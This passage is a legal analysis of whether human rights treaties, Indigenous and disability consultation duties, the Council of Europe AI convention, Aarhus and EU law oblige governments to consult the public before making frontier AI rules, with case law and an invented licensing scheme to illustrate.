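Article 25 fits rules made by governments, but companies decide much of the detail in frontier AI policy. Temperman argues that when a state privatises public services, it keeps its legal responsibility but loses control in practice, which weakens the right to public participation. SB 53 creates a similar problem by letting developers set the important thresholds. Nobody has established that Article 25 obliges a state to fix this problem.

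General Comment 25 expressly includes policy at the international level, so the right to take part may also cover agreements between governments. Maisley (2017), in *The international right of rights?*, argues that civil society groups already have a right under Article 25(a) to take part in making international law. He acknowledges that most international lawyers consider this desirable but not legally required. If he's right, the United States would have to give American groups some opportunity to contribute to any agreement with China on AI guardrails. The 2018 guidelines recommend a milder version, in which participation could take the form of observer status, an advisory committee or a general call for comments, depending on the forum.

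The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Public Participation Compliance* argues that the right also applies to political decisions made between elections. The Human Rights Committee's General Comment 25 supports this, since it covers policy-making in general. But the Committee hasn't gone so far as to conclude that officials must consult the public before each decision.

In the table below, "binding" means that a treaty's text imposes the obligation on states that have ratified it. "Persuasive" means that an official body supports the proposition but cannot impose it.

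| Proposition | Status |
|---|---|
| Citizens may take part in public affairs without discrimination or unreasonable restrictions | Binding, under Article 25 |
| Government policy on frontier AI counts as public affairs | Persuasive, and hard to dispute |
| A state may choose the modalities, so an affected group can't demand a particular one | Persuasive, from *Marshall* |
| People may obtain official information about an AI rule unless an exception applies | Article 19 is binding; the Committee's view that it covers state-held information is persuasive |
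| Governments should consult early, publish drafts and explain what they rejected | Persuasive, from the 2018 guidelines |
| States should make technology policy through participatory processes as far as possible | Persuasive, from the committee on economic, social and cultural rights |
| Article 25 requires public participation before officials approve a risky technology | Advocated by Brun; the Committee didn't rule on it |
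| Civil society has a right to help make international law | Advocated by Maisley |

The line between persuasive and binding interpretations is disputed. EODS's *The right to participation*, a guide to election standards, treats the interpretations of monitoring bodies as an integral part of international standards. That suits election observers, who need detailed criteria, but a government that rejects an interpretation can still reply that it ratified only the treaty.

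The UN's recent work on AI hasn't changed this picture much. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other stakeholders can discuss the subject but can't make binding rules. A UN working group reported the same year on how governments and businesses should respect human rights when they buy and deploy AI. In November, Shany concluded in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025) that the UN still had no detailed and broadly supported roadmap for applying human rights to AI. He found that most international documents were either very general or very technical.

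In a paper written at Oxford, the law professor Shany proposes an international AI bill of human rights that would start as soft law. The issues he sets out include access to AI systems, data protection, bias, transparency, manipulation and accountability, but not a public say in making AI rules. Drafters could add one, but they would have to decide whether to repeat Article 25's general wording or specify when a government must consult, whom it must consult and what happens if it doesn't.

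## Which groups already have their own right to be consulted?

The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires governments to consult disabled people, and a labour convention requires them to consult Indigenous peoples. The Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to express their views on matters that affect them. All three are more specific than Article 25 of the Covenant, but each covers only measures with some connection to the group. A compute threshold for frontier models affects everyone a little, so it's often unclear whether the connection is close enough. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has ratified none of the three.

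### Disabled people

Under Article 4(3) of the disability convention, states "shall closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people through their representative organisations. The duty covers laws and policies to carry out the convention, and other decisions on issues relating to disabled people. It binds the EU, which joined in its own name, and nearly every country, including China.

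In *General comment No. 7* (2018), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, interprets this duty as covering any measure that may affect disabled people's rights, even indirectly. It advises states to make consultation mandatory before approving laws, regulations and policies, whether or not they are mainly about disability. A government that denies a measure is covered has to prove that the measure would not affect disabled people disproportionately. That burden of proof would help a small organisation that suspects an AI rule will harm its members but can't inspect the systems involved.

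The committee counts an organisation as representative only if disabled people lead it, govern it and make up a clear majority of its members. A charity that provides services for disabled people doesn't qualify, because its interests as a provider may conflict with theirs. A company that sells captioning software wouldn't qualify either. The committee makes an exception for some family organisations, such as those supporting relatives with dementia.

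On issues directly related to disability, officials should give priority to these organisations' views and explain in an understandable format how they considered those views. This does not give the organisations a veto. The committee also wants them to be able to sue, and suggests that a court could suspend the procedure, send it back to an earlier stage or quash the decision. But the general comment is soft law, so a court can do these things only if national law allows it. The committee acknowledges an important gap between the convention's goals and what states do.

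### Indigenous peoples, and when they must consent

The main binding treaty on consulting Indigenous peoples is the International Labour Organization's *Convention concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries* (1989), usually called Convention 169. Article 6 requires governments to consult these peoples, in particular through their representative institutions, whenever they consider laws or administrative measures that may affect them directly. Governments must consult in good faith, with the aim of reaching agreement or obtaining consent. Only 24 states have ratified it, most of them in Latin America. They include Brazil and Mexico but not Canada, India or China.

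The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, is not a treaty. Article 19 says states shall consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent" before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. "Free" means without pressure, "prior" means before the decision, and "informed" means knowing the likely effects. Governments tend to read "in order to obtain" as a duty to seek consent, while many Indigenous organisations read it as a duty to get it. The governments' reading fits the wording slightly better, because Article 10 prohibits relocation "without" consent.

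Consent has mattered most in cases about land and water. Ángela Poma Poma raised alpacas and llamas in the Andes. Peru diverted a river and drilled wells to supply the coast, and the wetlands where her animals grazed dried out. Peru didn't dispute that 10,000 hectares of Aymara pasture had deteriorated or that thousands of animals had died. In *Poma Poma v. Peru* (Communication No. 1457/2006, 2009), the UN Human Rights Committee found a violation of Article 27 of the Covenant, which protects minority cultures. It said that when a measure substantially interferes with a community's culturally significant economic activities, effective participation requires "not mere consultation" but free, prior and informed consent. The measure must also be proportionate, so that it doesn't endanger the community's survival. A measure with only a limited impact doesn't necessarily violate Article 27.

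The same committee had rejected the Mi'kmaq leaders' claim in *Marshall*, but Poma Poma had lost her livelihood and relied on a different article. Her case therefore gives little support to a general right to be consulted.

The leading regional case is *Kichwa Indigenous People of Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012), in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against Ecuador. The state had let an oil company explore the Sarayaku people's territory in the Amazon without consulting them. The company cut down trees, built heliports and buried explosives there. Ecuador argued that the company had sought an understanding with local communities, but the court replied that a state can't hand its duty to consult to a company with an interest in the result. By the same reasoning, a government couldn't rely on OpenAI's or Anthropic's surveys to show that it had consulted an Indigenous people about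 an AI law.

The court requires consultation to begin at the planning stage, follow the people's own traditions of decision-making, explain the risks and aim for agreement. When the measure is a law, consultation must continue through every stage of drafting. The state must prove that it did all this. In an earlier case about the Saramaka people of Suriname, the court went further and required consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory. Where the impact is smaller, a genuine attempt to reach agreement is enough. Convention 169 normally requires consent before relocation, but it lets a state proceed without consent after a procedure in which the people can be effectively represented.

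In *Sarayaku*, the court also called the duty to consult a general principle of international law, which could bind states that are not party to Convention 169. It based this partly on decisions by national courts, including Canada's. Six years later, Canada's Supreme Court held that the duty does not apply to law-making, so the principle looks less secure for statutes than for projects on Indigenous land.

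The court has since linked consultation to political rights. It based *Sarayaku* on the right to property. In a case about Colombia's U'wa people, it also found a violation of the right to political participation, the American counterpart of Article 25, according to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Colombia Is Responsible for Failing to Fulfill Its Obligation* (2024). The same year, the court recognised Indigenous self-determination as a right in itself, as ASIL's *Expanding Frontiers of Indigenous Self-Determination* (2025) explains. These judgments depend on Indigenous peoples' distinct status, so other groups would struggle to use them.

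### Canada's duty to consult

Canada hasn't ratified Convention 169, but it has a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples. The duty arises when the Crown (the federal or a provincial government) knows of an established or claimed Aboriginal or treaty right and is considering conduct that may harm it. According to Mondaq's *Duty To Consult 101*, a legal guide, the depth of consultation depends on how strong the claim is and how serious the harm could be. The minimum is usually notice, information, a chance to comment and consideration of ways to reduce the harm. At most, the Crown may need consent. The duty guarantees a process but no particular result. Officials often leave parts of that process to the company behind a project, but the Crown remains responsible.

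The Mikisew Cree, a First Nation in northeastern Alberta, tried to extend this duty to law-making after the government introduced bills in 2012 that weakened environmental protection. In 2014 the Federal Court ruled that they were entitled to notice and a reasonable opportunity to make submissions when the bills went to Parliament, according to Fasken's *Duty to Consult Not Triggered by Law-Making Process* (2018). An appeal court reversed this, and the Supreme Court of Canada also ruled against the Mikisew in *Mikisew Cree First Nation v. Canada (Governor General in Council)* (2018).

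All nine judges agreed that the Federal Court had no jurisdiction over the claim, but they split seven to two on the duty to consult. The majority relied mainly on the separation of powers and parliamentary sovereignty. The lawyer Cam Cameron explains that they saw ministers developing a bill as taking part in legislation, which courts shouldn't supervise. Justices Abella and Martin disagreed, according to DGW Law's *Case Brief*. They argued that the duty to act honourably towards Indigenous peoples binds the whole government, including when it makes laws, because otherwise a government could avoid consultation by putting a harmful decision into a statute.

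The majority left some protection in place. Courts can still strike down an enacted law that infringes established rights, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *No Duty to Consult Indigenous Groups on Legislation*. Langlois' *The Supreme Court Rules on the Duty to Consult First Nations* reports that Justice Karakatsanis, one of the majority, also left open a challenge to laws that harm these rights in other ways. She distinguished statutes from regulations, which she considered executive acts. That distinction matters for AI because legislatures often leave thresholds and technical requirements to regulations.

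Later statutes have weakened the limit in *Mikisew Cree*, at least in British Columbia. The province passed a law in 2019, and the federal Parliament passed one in 2021, to bring their laws into line with the UN Declaration (Torys, 2026). The provincial law commits the government to consulting Indigenous peoples as it does this (BD&P, *BCCA on Gitxaala*).

The Gitxaała Nation tested the provincial law in a case about mining claims. In 2023 a trial judge found that the system for registering claims triggered the duty to consult, but didn't accept that the statute had made the UN Declaration part of provincial law. The judge gave the government 18 months to design a system that allowed for consultation, and the government introduced one, according to BLG (2026). In December 2025 the province's Court of Appeal went further, holding by two votes to one that courts can decide whether provincial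 laws are consistent with the Declaration, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *B.C. Court of Appeal Finds Mineral Tenure Regime Inconsistent with UNDRIP*. MLT Aikins' *UNDRIP Is the Law in British Columbia Today* describes the result as an enforceable obligation with immediate effect.

McCarthy Tétrault cautioned that a higher court could overturn the decision or the legislature could respond to it. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere in Canada, and the Declaration's effect on Canadian consultation law is still unsettled, according to Mondaq's guide. The Court of Appeal also didn't overrule *Mikisew Cree*, which concerned the constitution. A provincial legislature can promise more consultation than the constitution requires, but it can usually repeal that promise.

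### Children

Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child gives every child who can form views the right to express them freely in all matters affecting the child. States must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention.

The committee that monitors the convention also applies Article 12 to children as a group, although the article's wording fits a custody hearing better than a national consultation. In its General Comment 25 on the digital environment, issued in 2021, the committee advises states to involve children when they write laws and policies on digital technology, and to ensure that digital companies engage with children when designing products. (The Human Rights Committee's General Comment 25 is a different document.) The children's committee also warns against collecting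 too much data from children who take part. It consulted 709 children in 28 countries while preparing its comment.

Children's right to be heard is binding, but the advice to consult them on digital laws is only persuasive. Article 12 also doesn't mention representative organisations, so a government has more freedom to choose which children to ask. Still, children too young to vote have an argument that adult citizens lack, because a government can't claim that they already took part by voting.

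### Testing the rights on a licensing scheme

Suppose a government proposes the four-part licensing scheme below for powerful models. The table applies to a country that has ratified all three treaties.

| Part of the invented scheme | Disabled people | Indigenous peoples | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer needs a licence to release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
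| The regulator can withdraw an unlicensed model from every app that uses it | Strong, if accessibility tools depend on the model | Doubtful, unless a community's own tools depend on it | Fairly strong, if products made for children depend on it |
| A licensed developer may train on speech recordings in public archives | Doubtful | Strong, if the archives hold Indigenous languages | Doubtful |
| Chatbots must check ages and block some functions for under-16s | Strong, if the checks or limits shut out disabled users | Doubtful | Strong |

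The withdrawal power could suddenly take away the app a blind person uses to read their post. The disability committee lists accessibility requirements among the issues that directly affect disabled people, so the government should consult their organisations before creating this power. The government could then learn which apps depend on which models and allow time for a replacement.

The threshold is a harder case. Under the committee's approach, the government would have to show that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations has no disproportionate effect on disabled people. It might be able to show this if accessibility tools run on smaller models. If they use the largest models and the licence makes those more expensive, the effect could be serious. A government could reasonably object that this reading would require it to consult disability organisations about almost every law, but the test of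 disproportionate effect does exclude some rules. For example, a requirement to test models for help with biological weapons probably affects disabled people much like everyone else.

For Indigenous peoples, the provision on recordings matters more than the threshold. In *Sarayaku*, the Inter-American Court extended the duty to consult to matters that could affect a people's cultural and social life, which clearly includes language. Convention 169 also requires states to preserve Indigenous languages and promote their development. An elder who recorded stories for a language class didn't necessarily agree to let a company use them to build a voice model. Once a company has trained a model on the recordings, removing their influence is difficult, so consultation afterwards would come too late.

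Whether the government needs consent is less certain. *Poma Poma* concerned serious damage to a traditional livelihood, and training on recordings may not cause similar harm. Article 31 of the UN Declaration offers more support, because it gives Indigenous peoples the right to control their cultural heritage, including oral traditions. This is a good argument for consent, but it relies mostly on soft law. A requirement to check a chatbot's safety in Indigenous languages, without taking anyone's recordings, would normally call only for consultation.

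In Canada, the answer could depend on whether the provision is in a regulation or a statute. The federal Indigenous Languages Act of 2019 recognises that Aboriginal rights include rights related to language, so a First Nation could identify a right at stake. If the minister made a regulation letting developers use the recordings, the duty to consult would probably apply, provided the First Nation could show potential harm to that right. If Parliament put the same words in a statute, there would be no constitutional duty to consult beforehand under *Mikisew Cree*. The threshold by itself would rarely trigger the duty, whether it was set by regulation or statute. A data centre on land that a First Nation claims could easily trigger it, but the duty would then cover the data centre's approval, not the licensing rules for models.

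The age limits clearly affect children, who may know better than officials how they would get around an age check, or which functions they use for homework and which they use to talk about their problems. The threshold affects them mainly as members of the public. They may live with the consequences of advanced AI longer than adults will, but that is true of most long-term policy.

Disabled children could rely on two treaties. Article 4(3) of the disability convention expressly includes them, so their organisations have a firmer claim to be consulted than most other children do. A limit designed to stop children forming attachments to chatbots could, for example, also stop a 14-year-old who can't speak from using one to turn short notes into sentences.

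In the United States, tribes would have the best claim of the three groups. An executive order from 2000 directs federal agencies to consult tribes before adopting policies that substantially affect them, but it creates no right that a tribe can enforce in court.

### The criticism of Canada's AI strategy

Language recordings have already come up in the debate over Canada's June 2026 strategy, which promised "sovereign" AI infrastructure. Open Canada's *Canada Wants Sovereign AI. But Sovereign for Whom?* says that permission to record a language doesn't include permission to train an AI system on it. The article argues that the government was mainly concerned with computing power and control of the cloud, whereas First Nations have long asked who has authority over information about them. Their OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) would give that authority to each First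 Nation. Inuit and Métis have their own approaches, so the government couldn't satisfy all three by consulting one organisation.

This is criticism of a policy, not a legal challenge. A lawsuit against the strategy itself would be difficult because the claimant would have to identify a right that the strategy may harm, and a promise to build computing capacity is quite general. A decision to fund a particular dataset would be easier to challenge.

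Mondaq's *Canada's National AI Strategy* notes that the strategy relies on measures such as privacy reform and online safety instead of a general AI statute. This also leaves few AI-specific provisions to challenge. Article 12 supports asking children about those measures, which would partly protect them, but Canadian courts are unlikely to make Parliament consult children before it passes a bill.

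## Do treaties on AI and other technologies make consultation compulsory?

Canada has signed one treaty that deals directly with AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of Europe, 2024). It is the first binding international treaty on AI and opened for signature on September 5, 2024. Article 19 is about consulting the public in general, not only disabled people, Indigenous peoples or children, but its wording is weak enough that a government could comply and still issue a frontier AI rule that no outsider had seen. Older treaties on biomedicine, modified organisms and the environment go further, and one of them lets people go to court.

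### Article 19, phrase by phrase

Under Article 19, each state that joins "shall seek to ensure" that important questions about AI systems are, "as appropriate, duly considered through public discussion and multistakeholder consultation" in light of their social, economic, legal, ethical, environmental and other relevant implications.

"Shall seek to ensure" creates an obligation to try, so a government that invited comments and received none would have complied. The negotiators used firmer verbs in other articles. Under Article 15, a state "shall ensure" procedural safeguards for people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects. Under Article 16, it "shall assess" whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights.

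The "important questions" in Article 19 surely include when a model is too dangerous to release. But the article doesn't tie public discussion of those questions to any particular rule. A government could hold a national debate on AI safety in the spring, then sign an order on it in the autumn without consulting anyone on a draft.

The words "as appropriate" give states the most freedom. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) isn't an authoritative interpretation, but it can help readers understand the treaty. According to paragraph 121, these words let each state decide the topics, frequency and other details of consultation. A state might use surveys, workshops, citizen juries, expert panels or public hearings. The report also says that governments "could" tell participants how they used the results, so even the published reply is optional.

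"Multistakeholder consultation" is the most demanding phrase. In paragraph 120, the drafters list the general public, industry experts, academics, national human rights institutions and civil society. A private lunch with technology executives, like the one before the White House accord, wouldn't qualify. The treaty calls for both public discussion and consultation, so a government would have trouble relying on newspaper debate alone. The UN Human Rights Committee let France do roughly that in *Brun*, the case about modified maize.

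Paragraph 119 of the explanatory report weakens the case that consultation is compulsory. It says the article is meant to prompt states to encourage civic engagement "insofar as appropriate", and it calls discussion and consultation "recommended", although the treaty says states "shall" seek to ensure them. A government could cite this paragraph in its defense, and an opponent would reply that an explanatory report can't override the word "shall" in the treaty. The opponent has the better argument, but it would establish only a duty to make an effort.

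The soft wording goes back to the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), in which the committee's chair proposed that states "strive to ensure" public discussion of "fundamental questions" about AI. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave consultation its own article but kept "strive to ensure". Most of the chair's sentence closely follows a 1997 treaty on biomedicine, under which states "shall see to it" that such discussion happens. The chair therefore seems to have borrowed the older clause and replaced its verb with a weaker one.

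The final text refers to "important" questions instead of "fundamental" ones, which probably widens the provision a little. According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the states let 68 civil society and industry representatives join the negotiations as observers, but the drafting group's sessions were confidential. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell who wanted which words. Stoyanova finds that the negotiations lowered the treaty's concrete level of protection in general.

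### Not yet in force

Signing the treaty doesn't by itself oblige a government to consult anyone. As of October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, on May 15, 2026 (the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China, India or South Korea.

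The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU isn't a member, but all 27 of its member states are. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) planned for the EU to join without them, and the Commission would reconsider only if the EU failed to get 27 votes in the treaty's conference. Under that plan, the three ratifications would have to come from members outside the EU, such as Norway, Ukraine and the UK. If four more signatories ratified in December 2026, including three Council of Europe members, the treaty would enter into force on April 1, 2027.

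States must address the risks from private companies' AI, but each can either apply the treaty's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act. None of these choices would require OpenAI to consult the public before changing its Preparedness Framework, because Article 19 addresses governments.

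The Commission's proposal compares the treaty with the AI Act at some length but doesn't discuss Article 19. It reports no consultation under the heading that covers stakeholder consultations.

The exemptions matter a lot for frontier AI. A state doesn't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, and the treaty doesn't cover national defence or most research on systems that aren't yet available for use. If the United States ratified the treaty, it would presumably call the classified cyber benchmark in the June 2026 executive order a matter of national security.

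The explanatory report limits that argument. The exemption applies only "if and insofar as" an activity relates to national security, and if a system has both security and ordinary uses, the treaty still covers the ordinary ones. A government could therefore keep the benchmark secret but would have a weaker case for exempting rules on how companies sell the same models to the public. The research exemption might cover a limit on training runs, but the drafters mention questions about the early stages of design among the subjects for public discussion.

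### What would count as a breach

If the treaty were in force, a government could still breach Article 19 by making major decisions on AI for five years without organising any public discussion or consultation. If it couldn't show that it had ever tried to organise any, it would have failed in its duty to seek them.

Lesser failings probably wouldn't count as a breach. A government that allowed only ten days for comments, designed a survey badly or refused to publish a reply could still say that it had tried and had judged what was appropriate. If the United States had been bound in 2025, it could have cited its request for comments on the AI Action Plan, even though it made other AI rules without asking the public.

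Another state could object to a breach, but Article 29 provides only for negotiation or other peaceful means that the two governments agree on. The Conference of the Parties, which consists of government representatives, can hold public hearings and make non-binding recommendations, but the governments making them may have similar failings. Each state must also report to the conference within two years of joining.

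A national body may be more useful. Article 26 requires each state to have at least one independent mechanism to oversee compliance with the treaty, including Article 19. A data protection authority or human rights commission with this job could criticise a government for not consulting. But the explanatory report allows the mechanism to sit inside a government body, and the treaty doesn't give the mechanism the power to cancel a rule.

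Individuals have little legal basis for demanding consultation. The treaty's article on remedies covers human rights violations that result from AI systems, so it could help someone wrongly denied a benefit by an algorithm, but not someone who never got to comment on a compute threshold. Stoyanova notes that the European Court of Human Rights often uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret the European Convention. The court could cite Article 19 too, but only to interpret a right already in the European Convention, which contains no general right to take part in public affairs.

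### Biomedicine and modified organisms

The AI treaty adapts wording from the Oviedo Convention, a biomedicine treaty that about 30 European states have joined. Under Article 28, these states "shall see to it" that the fundamental questions raised by biology and medicine receive appropriate public discussion, and that there is appropriate consultation on possible applications. A state that had never held a public discussion about editing human embryos couldn't excuse itself by saying it had tried. But the word "appropriate" lets each state choose the procedure, and the convention's explanatory report calls discussion and consultation "recommended".

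Oviedo has no committee that hears complaints from the public. The European Court of Human Rights can give advisory opinions on the treaty if a government or the treaty's committee asks, but it can't decide a citizen's complaint under the treaty. In 2019 the Council of Europe's bioethics committee produced a helpful guide to holding public debates, but the guide does little to make an unwilling government hold one.

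The Cartagena Protocol of 2000, which governs trade in living modified organisms such as genetically modified seeds, is firmer. It has more than 170 parties, including China and the EU. Under Article 23(2), they "shall" consult the public when making decisions about these organisms, such as whether to allow the import of a modified maize, and publish the results while protecting confidential information.

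The protocol's weakness is that it requires states to consult "in accordance with their respective laws and regulations". This phrase is more naturally read as letting states decide how they consult, but not whether they do. A government with no consultation law could argue that it has nothing to comply with, but that reading would make the word "shall" meaningless. Either way, the protocol doesn't set a minimum comment period or guarantee access to a court. Only states can bring cases to its compliance committee, so a farmers' organisation with a complaint about its own government would need to persuade another government to bring the case.

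### How the Aarhus Convention makes participation enforceable

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 covers environmental decisions in most of Europe and parts of Central Asia. Its strictest rules, in Article 6, apply to permits for specific projects. An annex lists the types of project covered, such as nuclear power stations, refineries and large waste sites, so a government can't easily claim that a project isn't important enough to consult on.

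Before deciding on a listed project, the authority must tell the people concerned, early and effectively, what the developer wants to do, who will decide and how to comment. It must give them the relevant documents and enough time to prepare, while all options are still open. Anyone may submit comments that they consider relevant. The authority must take "due account" of the outcome of the consultation and publish its decision with reasons, but it can still approve a project that most people opposed.

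People with a sufficient interest can ask a court, or another independent body set up by law, to review whether the decision was lawful, including whether the authority followed these steps. Environmental organisations that meet the requirements of national law automatically count as having an interest. The review procedure must be fair, timely and not prohibitively expensive. A court can therefore stop a project because the consultation was defective, without deciding whether the project is a good idea.

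Aarhus also has a compliance committee of independent experts, and members of the public can complain to it directly. After a complaint from Germany, the committee found that the UK hadn't given people there a proper chance to learn about the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant and take part in the decision. Aarhus forbids discrimination by citizenship or residence, so people abroad had a claim that Article 25 of the Covenant wouldn't have given them. The finding didn't stop construction, because the committee can't quash a permit. The parties to Aarhus can endorse the committee's findings and, in serious cases, suspend a country's privileges under the treaty.

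The original treaty was vague about genetically modified organisms. In 2005 the parties adopted an amendment requiring early and effective public participation before a government permits their sale or release into the environment. It allows exceptions, including for some releases where the authorities already have enough experience with the organism in similar conditions. The amendment entered into force in April 2025 for the states that had accepted it. It covers decisions on whether to permit the kind of field trial that André Brun objected to.

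Under the amendment, authorities can't treat the risk assessment, the intended uses or the plans for monitoring and emergencies as confidential. But the right to go to court is weaker than for projects under Article 6, because it extends to other articles only where national law provides for it.

### General rules get weaker protection than permits

Most frontier AI rules resemble environmental regulations more than permits for power stations. Article 8 of the Aarhus Convention covers such regulations when they could significantly affect the environment, but its language is softer than the convention's language on permits. Governments must "strive to promote" effective participation while options are open. They "should" publish drafts, allow enough time and let the public comment. They must take the result into account "as far as possible". Parliaments are exempt when they act as legislators.

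This difference makes some sense. A permit often affects identifiable neighbours, who may lose their homes or clean water, whereas a general rule affects many people a little, and elected politicians can answer for it. But the difference is awkward for AI, because a country that copied Aarhus without changes would give the public a strong right to comment on a licence for one model and a weak right to comment on the threshold that decides which models need a licence.

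Even Article 8 is more useful than Article 19 of the AI treaty because it identifies the decision that calls for participation, describes the main steps, and allows complaints to the compliance committee.

| Provision | Strength of wording | Scope | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI convention, Article 19 (not in force) | Weak: states "shall seek to ensure" consultation "as appropriate" | Important questions about AI, with exemptions for security, defence and most research | Negotiation between states, non-binding recommendations and national oversight |
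| Oviedo, Article 28 | Moderate: states "shall see to it", but choose what is appropriate | Fundamental questions in biology and medicine, and possible applications | No complaints procedure for the public |
| Cartagena, Article 23(2) | Firm: states "shall" consult, in accordance with national law | Decisions on living modified organisms | A compliance committee that only states can approach |
| Aarhus, Article 6 | Strong: "shall", with detailed steps | Permission for listed projects and others with significant environmental effects | Courts, and a committee open to the public |
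| Aarhus amendment on modified organisms | Strong, with some exceptions | Permission to release or sell them | The same committee, and courts where national law allows |
| Aarhus, Article 8 | Weak verb, but with recommended steps | Government regulations with significant environmental effects | The same committee, and courts where national law allows |

### Drafting a binding duty for AI

Cartagena shows that a firm verb isn't enough without a procedure and a way for the public to complain. An AI treaty that took the best parts of Aarhus might contain a clause like this invented one:

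> Before adopting a rule on the development or release of frontier AI, a public authority shall publish the draft and its reasons, allow anyone at least 60 days to comment, take due account of the comments, and publish a reasoned reply with the final rule. Anyone who commented, or lost the chance to comment, may ask a court to review whether the authority met these duties.

The hardest part is defining "rule". The Aarhus Convention works well for power stations because building one requires permission, but most countries don't require permission to release an AI model. If the definition covered only formal regulations, a government could avoid consultation by negotiating a voluntary accord. The definition should therefore include any document in which an authority sets or endorses standards for developers.

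To limit secrecy, the drafters could follow the amendment on genetically modified organisms by listing what a government must always publish, such as the kinds of capability that bring a model under review.

Emergencies need an exception, because a rule against a newly discovered way to make a pathogen should not have to wait 60 days. One solution is to let the authority act at once but have the rule expire after six months unless the authority has consulted on a permanent version. Without the expiry date, governments would be tempted to call rules urgent just to avoid consultation.

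The clause could go into a separate protocol to the AI convention, whose preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. Amending the convention would be harder because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect. Stoyanova reports three arguments from the Council of Europe's feasibility study for keeping the convention general: detailed obligations might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation. The first and third arguments are weaker against a duty to consult, because a comment procedure doesn't go out of date when models improve and doesn't determine the content of the rules.

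The argument about willingness to join is stronger. The United States belongs to none of the three older treaties, and China belongs only to the Cartagena Protocol, so a strict protocol would probably start with a few European states. The UK would be the most useful early member. Google DeepMind is based there, and the British government has already signed the AI convention and accepted the Aarhus rules for environmental decisions.

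## Must the EU consult before it changes its AI law?

So far only the EU has ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, but the EU's own treaties contain a firmer duty to consult than the convention does. Under Article 11(3) of the Treaty on European Union, the European Commission "shall carry out broad consultations with parties concerned". The Commission proposes nearly all EU laws, so people who answer its consultations are addressing the officials who write the first draft.

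In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act after a four-week call for evidence and without an impact assessment, a study comparing the likely effects of different options. The Commission probably did enough to satisfy the treaties, but it's much less clear that it followed its own rules.

### From the treaties to the Commission's handbook

Article 10(3) of the same treaty gives every citizen the right to participate in the democratic life of the Union and requires the EU to take decisions as openly as possible. Neither this article nor Article 11(3) specifies how long a consultation must last or whether people must see a draft.

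Protocol 2 to the treaties, which has the same legal force, requires the Commission to consult widely before it proposes a law. The Commission may skip this step in cases of "exceptional urgency", but it must then give its reasons in the proposal.

In 2016, the Commission made an agreement on better law-making with the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. The Commission agreed to assess the impact of proposals likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects, and to consult "as widely as possible" when doing so.

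Under the Commission's Better Regulation guidelines and their "toolbox", a proposal that needs an impact assessment also needs an online public consultation of at least twelve weeks. The Commission can skip both for good reasons, such as "political urgency". It should then publish its evidence in a shorter "analytical document" within three months of making the proposal.

The "political urgency" test in the Commission's internal handbook is looser than the "exceptional urgency" test in Protocol 2. A handbook can't weaken a treaty, so the Commission may sometimes be free to skip the twelve-week procedure but still have to consult widely in some other way.

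### What judges will enforce

EU courts annul laws when lawmakers fail to consult a specific body that the treaties require them to consult. In *Roquette Frères v Council* (1980), the Court of Justice struck down a regulation on a sweetener because the Council had adopted it without waiting for Parliament's opinion.

The public has had less success in court. In *Atlanta* (1999), a banana importer argued that the EU should have heard it before changing the import rules. The Court answered that the right to be heard in a decision about a particular person doesn't extend to general legislation. Article 11(3) is newer than that judgment, so a claimant could argue that the law has since changed, but no EU court appears to have annulled a law for breaching that article.

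A missing impact assessment is a better ground, though still not a strong one. *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019) concerned a firearms directive that the Commission had proposed five days after the November 2015 attacks in Paris. The Court held that an assessment must normally take place when a proposal is likely to have significant effects. Legislators can do without one in special circumstances if they have enough other information to judge whether the measure is proportionate. The Court found that they had enough in this case, and the Czech Republic lost. Spain had won a related case in 2006, when the Court annulled parts of a support scheme for cotton growers because the Council couldn't show that it had considered labour costs. Both cases depended on what information the legislators had, and a consultation matters here mainly as one way of getting it.

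Organisations can go to court themselves to enforce the right of access to documents. In *ClientEarth v Commission* (2018), an environmental law group persuaded the court to overturn the Commission's refusal to release draft impact assessments. But this right is of little use when the Commission hasn't prepared an impact assessment.

The Better Regulation rules state that they aren't legally binding. Even so, the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* relies on *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about cartel fines. The Court held there that an authority limits its own discretion by publishing rules of conduct, and may breach equal treatment or legitimate expectations if it departs from them without good reason. A company can use this argument against a fine, but using it to overturn a law would be harder, because Parliament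 and the Council adopt the law and the Commission's Better Regulation rules don't bind them.

Most people couldn't bring such a case anyway. Member states can challenge any EU law, but a private claimant has to show that the law concerns them directly and individually, which is nearly impossible for a general regulation.

| Rule | What it asks of the Commission | Likely consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
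| Treaty, Articles 10(3) and 11(3) | Act openly and consult broadly | Binding, but no known annulment |
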